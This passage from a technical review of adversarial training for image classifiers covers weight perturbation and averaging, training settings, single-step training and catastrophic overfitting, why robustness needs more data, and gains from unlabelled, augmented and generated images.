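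$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *v* is a change to the weights, and *v<sub>l</sub>* is the part of it in layer *l*. The constant γ limits this change relative to the size of the layer's own weights θ<sub>l</sub>, and is typically 0.005, or half a percent. For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

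1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights θ.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and move the weights one step in the direction that most raises the batch's average loss. This gives *v*.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + *v* and update the weights with it.
4. Subtract *v* again.

Adding and subtracting *v* cancel out, so the complete update is:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+v)$$

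where η is the learning rate and *L* is now the batch's average loss. The original weights move according to a gradient measured at a worse point nearby. Training therefore favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which is what a flat landscape means.

The PAC-Bayes bound, a result from learning theory, gives a reason to expect AWP to improve test results. For a network with randomly perturbed weights, it limits the average robust error on new data to the sum of three terms: the training error, the average increase in that error from the perturbation, and a remainder. AWP reduces the worst-case increase, which is at least as large as the average. The bound applies to error rates under an exact attack, so it motivates AWP but doesn't guarantee how well AWP works in practice.

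On a ResNet-18, plain adversarial training peaked at 52.79% accuracy under 20-step PGD and ended at 44.44%. With adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), it peaked at 55.39% and ended at 54.73%. AWP nearly eliminated the late drop and also raised the peak, which early stopping cannot do. It increased training time by about 8%. On a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, AWP raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04% and that of TRADES by about three points. Robust self-training, which already used extra images, gained only half a point.

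Larger values of γ made the landscape flatter and narrowed the gap between training and test robustness, as the explanation predicts. But at γ = 0.02, robust accuracy fell on both training and test images because the network could no longer fit the training data well. Random changes to the weights did not help at any size, because small ones did not change the landscape and large ones disrupted training.

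### Weight averaging

*Weight averaging* also aims at flatter regions, but does not change how the network learns. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) keeps a running average of the weights with τ = 0.9995, so each new set of weights contributes 0.05% to the average. The average mostly reflects the last 2,000 steps, or about five epochs in that setup. Individual updates push the weights back and forth, and averaging cancels much of this movement. After training, only the averaged weights are used to classify images.

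Pan and Yao report that averaging raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49% under AutoAttack. It lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36% and made training only 1% longer. The six-point gain probably overstates what averaging adds to a well-tuned run, because Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reached 48.51% without averaging in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, using the same type of network but a different learning-rate schedule.

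Weight averaging does not fully prevent robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) shows that after the learning rate drops, the average gradually includes more overfitted weights, so the averaged network also becomes less robust. Combining averaging with guidance from other trained networks nearly eliminated the drop from best to final robust accuracy, but *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* found that this depends on τ and on the epoch at which averaging starts. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

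### Ordinary settings can matter more than a new method

Pang and colleagues compared the training settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found little agreement. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, varied by a factor of five. They then changed one setting at a time, always keeping the weights that did best under 10-step PGD. Weight decay had the largest effect. The robust accuracies below are from AutoAttack:

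| Weight decay | Plain, WideResNet-34-10 | Plain, WideResNet-34-20 | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.43% | 47.58% | not reported |
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 49.03% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.26% | 53.83% |

TRADES is about two points ahead of plain adversarial training when both use the same weight decay. But the original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. With those settings, plain training is ahead by more than a point, so comparing the published networks would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

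The table also matters for comparing architectures, because raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added almost six points of robust accuracy, while doubling the network's width added about one. Clean accuracy on the WideResNet-34-10 stayed between 85.87% and 86.14% throughout, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on clean images would not notice the loss of robustness.

Other settings had smaller effects. On the WideResNet-34-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, and raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back up to 55.49%. On a ResNet-18, using Adam instead of the usual gradient descent with momentum lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by more than four points. *Label smoothing*, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, raised robust accuracy by up to about one point.

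These experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that the best settings may differ elsewhere. Still, the reported gains for many of the new objectives are one to three points, less than weight decay alone can produce. Such a gain is convincing only if the same researchers trained the baseline with equally good settings.

### Single-step training

Early stopping saves computation, but PGD still makes every epoch expensive. A cheaper method is to train with the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues:

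$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_xL(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

A training step then costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, instead of eight times as much with seven-step PGD.

FGSM training often fails suddenly, with robust accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. The network has adapted to FGSM in particular and still resists it, so the training loss does not show the failure. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and reduces robustness on test images while robustness on training images still improves.

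FGSM relies on the loss changing roughly linearly between the clean image and the perturbation limit. Training can make the loss so curved that a full step lands on a harmless image, even though harmful ones remain within the limit. This is a form of gradient masking. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for 10-step PGD training.

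The remedy in *Fast is better than free* was to start each attack from a random point within the limit. This doesn't remove the cause, but *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, a random start helps because it makes the total perturbation smaller on average, so the straight-line assumption is more accurate.

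*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests instead that random starts help the network recover after a collapse has begun. As evidence, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust when it switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. This shows that recovery is possible but does not rule out the other explanation.

### The present state of fast adversarial training

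Lin's December 2025 thesis connects the collapse to *abnormal adversarial examples*, attacked images that fail to mislead the network even though the attack was meant to raise the loss. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin adds a penalty that suppresses these examples and reports that it prevents the collapse. He also finds that collapsed networks depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let them resist the training attack without being truly robust, and he disrupts these shortcuts by changing the weights during training.

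The penalty has had mixed results in independent tests. Pan and Yao combined it with N-FGSM, a version of FGSM training with stronger random noise. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below N-FGSM alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it averaged 8.74% over three runs with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run must have done very badly.

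Their benchmark gives all methods the same architecture, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trains each one for 100 epochs and bans extra data. It keeps the weights that do best on held-out images under PGD, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
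| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, while LIET removes label information that can lead to the collapse. Pan and Yao write that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This holds against the first row, but the second row is the fair comparison because it uses weight averaging, as the fast methods do. NuAT and LIET come within half a point of the second row in less than half the time. On CIFAR-100, however, NuAT reaches only 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET and 26.90% for PGD with averaging.

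Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse by saving the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Within one interval, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46%. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to move the network back to the robust weights.

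Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. His single-step method, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it. The four runs with the rule averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, which matches PGD and weight averaging, and took roughly half the training time.

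A small delay in the reset can change the result greatly. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.94%. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, because its average eventually drifts too. In one run of Pan's own method, robust accuracy collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images, so the rule could not have detected the collapse.

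## Why does robustness need more data than accuracy?

When Rice and colleagues compared remedies for robust overfitting, only extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already given a reason to expect this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They constructed a simple classification problem and proved that robustness on it requires far more examples than clean accuracy does, whatever the training method or network.

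### A problem where one example is enough for clean accuracy

The problem has two equally likely classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution around the centre of its class *y*:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\ \sigma^{2}I)$$

The two classes are centred at θ\* and −θ\*, and the learner does not know θ\*. This vector has length √*d*, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, so in high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the difference between the class centres in that coordinate.

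A learner can still classify well after seeing one labelled example. It multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector *w* = *yx*, then labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with *w*. The class signals in the example and the new input contribute *d* to this product, and their noise contributes a random amount of about σ²√*d*. If σ is a small enough multiple of *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, the noise term is a small multiple of *d*, so the signal is larger. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is then at most 1% with high probability.

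An attacker who can shift every input number by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the same adding-up effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described. After one example the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the attack lowers the score by about εσ*d*, which is more than the whole signal when *d* is large. Averaging *yx* over *n* examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √*n*, so the learner needs roughly ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√*d*.

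No other method can do much better. The main theorem states that any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/*d*) when

$$n\ \le\ c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for some constant *c*. An error of one half is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

The constants in the proofs are too loose to give a useful count for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where *d* = 3,072. For ε = ¼, they guarantee that 222 examples are enough, but the lower bound is less than one example. It is more informative to calculate the accuracy of the averaging classifier directly. The approximate figures below assume that σ = *d*<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 7.4, ε = ¼ and every entry of θ\* is 1:

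| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 31% |
| 4 | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 92% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 99% |

This classifier needs about six examples for 99% clean accuracy and about twenty for 99% robust accuracy. The difference grows with the dimension *d*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √*d* is seven times as large as for a 32 by 32 colour image.

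### Why no algorithm can avoid the lower bound

The proof treats θ\* as a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of θ\* from *n* labelled examples is μ, their average shrunk towards zero. Given only those examples, a new input from the positive class is normally distributed around μ, and one from the negative class around −μ with the same spread.

If no entry of μ is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attacker needs only the training examples, and the same shift works against every classifier trained on them.

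With few examples, the entries of μ are small. Their typical size is √(*n*/(σ² + *n*)), and with high probability the largest is at most 2√(2 log *d*) times that. This bound is below ε whenever *n* ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log *d*), and substituting σ² ∝ √*d* gives the theorem.

### How far the theorem applies to images

Real images may be easier than this. Schmidt and colleagues note that the noise in real images may be smaller, or that an algorithm may work for the θ\* of real images even if it fails for most other values of θ\*. Such an algorithm would have some knowledge of images built in, as convolutional networks already do.

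They also give a second model, in which the need for extra data depends on the classifier. Its inputs consist only of the values +1 and −1, each flipped with some probability. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1, and can then be robust after a single example. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and replacing the first convolution with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A suitable architecture can therefore replace some of the data, but only if it matches a property of the data.

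The evidence for the theorem's prediction on natural images is experimental. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and kept the best result for each subset size and attack strength. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

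*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that additional training data can raise a robust model's clean accuracy, lower it, or lower it at first and then raise it. The paper also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap in clean performance between a robust model and a standard one.

### Why the extra images need no labels

Labelling is usually the most expensive part of collecting data, but robustness mostly does not depend on labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part needs labels.

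*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that the extra data needed for robustness in the Gaussian model can be unlabelled. The learner trains a first classifier on a few labelled examples and uses it to assign *pseudo-labels* (its own guesses) to a large unlabelled set. It then averages the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label. If a third of the guesses are wrong, they cancel a third that are right, leaving the class signal in the average at about a third of its size. The signal still points in the same direction, and the sign of the score depends only on direction. The noise in the average keeps shrinking as the unlabelled set grows.

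The learner needs only as many labels as it would for reasonable clean accuracy. The number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows with dimension at the same rate as the number of labelled ones would, although the proven constant is 72 times larger. If half the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant, meaning that they belong to neither class, the learner needs four times as many in total.

### Robust self-training

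Carmon and colleagues turned this into a method for neural networks, *robust self-training*:

1. Train a standard classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Theirs was a WideResNet-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to 500,000 additional images.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images, so training used each original image ten times as often as each new one. The first classifier is not robust, but it only has to label unattacked images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes the final network as imitating the accurate standard classifier over more of the data distribution while also learning to be robust.

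The result was 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against this network. The published TRADES network, which is slightly larger, had 84.9% and 55.4%. Several further experiments help to show how much of this gain came from the data:

- **Same architecture without extra images.** A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES and early stopping reached 54.1% robust accuracy, so the extra images added about eight points. They also prevented the late fall in robustness that appeared without them.
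- **Extra images without robust training.** Ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.
- **Extra images without pseudo-labels.** When the extra images entered only the stability term of the loss, robust accuracy was 56.5%. Although stability needs no labels in principle, fixed pseudo-labels accounted for most of the practical gain.
- **Correct labels instead of pseudo-labels.** SVHN has an additional training set of 531,000 labelled images. At a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without this set, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the correct labels.

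The SVHN experiment is the cleanest of these because the extra images come with the dataset. Using the correct labels for those images added less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images matched the robustness of TRADES with all 50,000 labels, although the classifier that selected the extra images had used all the labels.

A stronger attack might reduce the measured gain, so Carmon and colleagues also tested a version with *certified* robustness, which gives a statistical guarantee against every attack within the limit. This version adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. At a limit of 2/255, the extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

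Extra images seem to have diminishing returns. The first 100,000 gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this, because they did not tune the training for each amount of data, and a run with only 40,000 extra images did worse than the baseline.

### Concurrent work and robust pre-training

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proposed a very similar method, *unsupervised adversarial training*. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. Using images from outside CIFAR-10 improved on the best previous result by four points.

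In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used labelled images from a different task. They trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, then continued on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have different classes, so the benefit must come from the features the network learned. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a gain of about ten points over the best previous result. However, Carmon and colleagues note that an attack with 1,000 restarts later reduced the network's robust accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

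RobustBench tests all three WideResNet-28-10 networks with AutoAttack. It has no comparable TRADES entry for this architecture without extra data, so the last row is a WideResNet-34-10, tested at a slightly smaller limit of 7.9/255:

| Method | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | Unlabelled images | 86.46% | 56.03% |
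| Robust pre-training | ImageNet, with labels | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |

Pre-training is less than two points ahead of TRADES, so most of its original ten-point gain came from comparing it with a weak baseline. All three methods with extra data beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, which supports the view that the conflict between the two on CIFAR-10 comes partly from limited data. The three methods are harder to compare with each other because they used different images and training settings.

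Several leaderboard entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also allow a rough comparison between the effects of extra data and network size. A WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it. A WideResNet-28-10, which has about a seventh of the weights, reached 62.76% with extra data. That is more than five points better than the larger network without extra data and about three points worse than the larger network with it.

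### Where the extra images came from

Carmon and colleagues took their images from *80 Million Tiny Images*, whose creators had built it by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection. Most of the other images show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh class for everything else. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it most confidently. They estimate that 90–95% of the selected images were relevant, although many of those classified as frogs or deer showed something else.

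Such a close source could inflate the gain if it contained copies of test images. Even without a correct label, a copy would teach the network to keep its prediction stable around that test image. Carmon and colleagues therefore removed every image within a set pixel distance of any test image, equivalent to a typical difference of 36 out of 255 per colour value. This removed about 13.5 million of the 79.3 million images, probably far more than the number of copies of the 10,000 test images. The filter could still miss shifted or mirrored copies, because it compares images pixel by pixel.

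Even without copies, the gain depends on how closely the extra images match the task. In a test with a smaller network, replacing the extra images with 500,000 random ones from the same collection removed almost all the benefit. A mixture with 80% relevant images did about as well as the full selected set. The eight-point gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore be hard to repeat for tasks without a large pool of similar images.

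That pool is no longer officially available. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its keywords included racist and sexist slurs. Its creators at MIT withdrew it and asked researchers to stop using it, because the images were too numerous and too small to check reliably by hand. The ten leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all use generated images instead.

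## How do augmented and generated images improve robustness?

After the Tiny Images collection was withdrawn, researchers needed another source of extra images. *Augmentation* randomly alters the existing training images each time they are used. *Generation* trains a second network on the existing images and then uses it to produce new ones. Neither method requires new photographs, so it is not obvious that they could supply the data needed for robustness.

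### Why augmentation seemed not to work

Nearly all CIFAR-10 training already includes a simple augmentation, which adds a border of four pixels to each image, cuts out a random 32 by 32 crop and sometimes flips it. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that random crops raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 42.27% with no augmentation to 53.66%.

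Stronger augmentations further improve ordinary training, but for several years they did not improve adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that neither cutout nor mixup improved on early stopping. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) likewise reports that an augmentation can improve ordinary classification without reducing errors under attack.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that Mixup prevented the fall in robust accuracy late in training, but its peak accuracy was lower than with plain cropping. *CutMix*, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, also prevented the fall and had about the same peak as cropping. Early stopping already avoids the fall, so a researcher who compared only the best saved weights would see no benefit from either method.

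### CutMix with weight averaging

A flat training curve is useful for weight averaging. If a network's output changes roughly linearly with its weights, averaging the weights from many training steps has the same effect as averaging the predictions of many networks. This works best when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. With plain cropping, the later weights are less robust, so including them makes the averaged network less robust. With CutMix, the weights stay about equally robust and still make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three sets of weights from one run on 10,000 attacked test images, and each set misclassified on average 888 images that the other two got right.

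Averaging raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 from 53.66% to 54.44% with the cropping baseline, and from about 52.5% to 57.50% with CutMix. A longer average always helped with CutMix, but with cropping it helped only up to a point. These figures come from AutoAttack's gradient attacks combined with another targeted attack, which together give almost the same results as the full AutoAttack.

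| Network, with weight averaging | Cropping, clean / robust | CutMix, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% / 50.52% | 80.57% / 52.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32% / 54.44% | 86.09% / 57.50% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 85.80% / 55.69% | 87.80% / 59.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02% / 57.17% | 87.25% / 60.07% |

The WideResNet-28-10 with CutMix was slightly more robust than the much larger WideResNet-70-16 without it. The ResNet-18 gained less robustness than the larger networks and lost clean accuracy, perhaps because it was too small to fit the harder images.

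Mixup improved on cropping by only 0.91 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending whole images destroys fine local detail, while pasting a rectangle keeps it intact. In support of this, CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide, and mixup worked best when the blended image stayed close to one of the originals. The benefit of CutMix also depends on the dataset. It added only half a point on SVHN, and Rebuffi and colleagues explain that these photographs often show several digits, so a pasted patch can confuse the label.

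### Augmentation without weight averaging

Li and Spratling (2023) argue in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* that augmentation can work on its own, and that its hardness and diversity decide whether it does. Their scheme, IDBH, combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) tested IDBH on a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy under the stronger of two attacks fell only from 50.66% at the best epoch to 50.00% at the last. Weight averaging still helped that paper's own training method, raising its result from 51.54% to 52.30%.

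Harder images reduce overfitting because they are more difficult to memorise. But if they are too hard for the network to fit, both clean and robust accuracy fall, according to *AROID* (2023). The right hardness therefore depends on the network, and AROID trains a second model to choose the augmentation for each image during training.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested the effect of augmentation diversity on datasets where some classes have far more images than others. Single augmentations brought no substantial gain, but robustness rose steadily as training drew from a larger set. Three augmentations that were harmful alone helped as part of the set. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) also found that newer augmentations helped only in combination with classical ones such as flips and rotations.

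### Training on generated images

An augmented image is usually close to the image it came from. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, argue that this limits its value, and that extra images should also *complement* the training set by showing something it lacks. They obtained such images as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
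2. Draw images from the generator and label each one with the classifier, until there are 100,000 for each class.
3. For two of the weaker generators, draw five million images instead and keep the 100,000 in each class that the classifier labels most confidently.
4. Train a new network adversarially on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion.

The last step changes the formula for adversarial training to:

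$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\text{train}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),c(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟̂ is the distribution of generated images, *c(x)* is the label from the ordinary classifier, and α is the share of real images. In practice Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss. They counted every 50,000 training images as one epoch, so generating more images did not make an epoch longer.

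Gowal and colleagues compared four generators with a deliberately crude one, which fits a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and produces only coloured blurs. The best of the four was DDPM, a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. To measure how well the generated images complement the real ones, they mixed 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images. They then used the features of a standard classifier to find each generated image's nearest neighbour among all the others. With an ideal generator, about a third of these neighbours would be training images, a third test images and a third other generated images.

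| Generator | Nearest neighbour in training / test / generated set | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.1% / 0.2% / 99.7% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% / 12.1% / 75.9% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% / 14.8% / 70.2% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% / 27.2% / 44.7% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% / 29.2% / 41.5% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The same WideResNet-28-10 reached 54.44% without generated images, so even the blurs added almost a point. For mixup, 90% of the nearest neighbours were training images and only 4% were test images. StyleGAN2 has a better FID, the usual measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, than DDPM, but DDPM gave 2.6 points more robustness. Gowal and colleagues caution that distances between features are an imprecise measure.

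The best share of real images depended on the generator. For the blurs it was 80%, and shares from 50% to 90% helped, but smaller shares did harm. Training on a million DDPM images and no real ones reached 58.43%, better than training on the real images alone. Training on BigGAN images alone reached 43.34%. That network was robust on about 95% of new BigGAN images, which suggests that the BigGAN images were too alike for the network to learn much from them about real ones.

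A WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% with 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs. The same architecture had reached 65.87% with extra photographs from Tiny Images, so generated images made up for the loss of that collection. A ResNet-18 trained in the same way reached 58.50%, more than the 57.14% that a WideResNet-70-16, with about 24 times as many weights, reached without generated images.

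### How a generator can help without seeing new photographs

The generator's only information about the true distribution comes from the same 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues nevertheless give two sets of conditions, each sufficient for training on generated images to be as good as training on unlimited real ones.

When the network being trained has limited capacity, the classifier that labels the generated images must be right on every realistic image, and the generator must match the true distribution exactly. The network can't fit every image, so it has to use its capacity on the ones that matter.

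A network with unlimited capacity does not need an exact match. The labels must still be right, and the generator must have some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of realistic images. It must also not produce altered images that lie within the attack limit of a realistic one and fool the labelling classifier, because these would get the wrong label, but such images hardly ever arise by chance. Under these conditions, unrealistic images do no harm because the network can fit them too, which explains how coloured blurs can help.

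No real system meets the conditions, so Gowal and colleagues tested how violating them affects robustness. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with labels from a classifier with only 74.47% clean accuracy still reached 58.15% robust accuracy. In another test, BigGAN images stood in for real ones, and the training set contained 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes. On new BigGAN images, the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 was 17.37 percentage points higher than that of a ResNet-18. A large network can thus partly make up for a poor generator, so the benefits of data and network size cannot be measured entirely separately.

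### The distance between generated and real images

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, give a bound that makes the trade-off more precise. They measure the robustness of a classifier *f* as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that *f* gets wrong. Robustness on real images is then at least the robustness on the generated training images minus two penalties. One penalty is for overfitting to a finite sample, and a generator can reduce it by supplying more images. The other is for the difference between the generated and the real distribution:

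$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})-\mathrm{Rob}(f,\mathcal{D})\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

The *conditional Wasserstein distance* on the right is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing real images with generated images of the same class. The bound follows because if two images are a distance *r* apart, their distances to the nearest mistake differ by at most *r*. It holds for every classifier if both distributions have the same class proportions. Generated images therefore help when reducing overfitting improves robustness more than their difference from real images reduces it. The bound concerns an average distance, though, so it does not directly give robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255.

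This distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute called ARC. They train a classifier to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker alters both. Without an attacker, even a small network can tell them apart almost perfectly for every generator. As the attack limit grows, the classifier's accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls faster when the generated images are closer to the real ones. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line.

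To test the measure, they trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, without any real images. The DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the 50,000 real images. StyleGAN came second with 45.0%, and the worst generator gave 32.4%. ARC ranked all seven in the correct order, whereas FID was wrong by 1.7 places on average. This is good evidence, but it comes from one dataset, and the theory does not guarantee a correct ranking. The conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC but may be much larger, so a low ARC does not prove that two distributions are close.

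When Sehwag and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on a mix of real and DDPM images, it reached 60.6%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network, which used no generated images. StyleGAN images gave 52.5%, slightly less than the TRADES network. The comparison with TRADES probably overstates the gain from DDPM images, because each batch contained a generated image for every real one, which doubled the training time, and the published TRADES network did not use the best training settings. Gowal and colleagues trained networks both with and without generated images and measured a gain of 6.29 points.

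### Better diffusion models

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) follows almost the same procedure as *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), but replaces DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that has a lower FID and needs only about 20 sampling steps. The version of EDM it uses also takes the desired class as an input, so no classifier is needed to label the generated images.

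| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million DDPM | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
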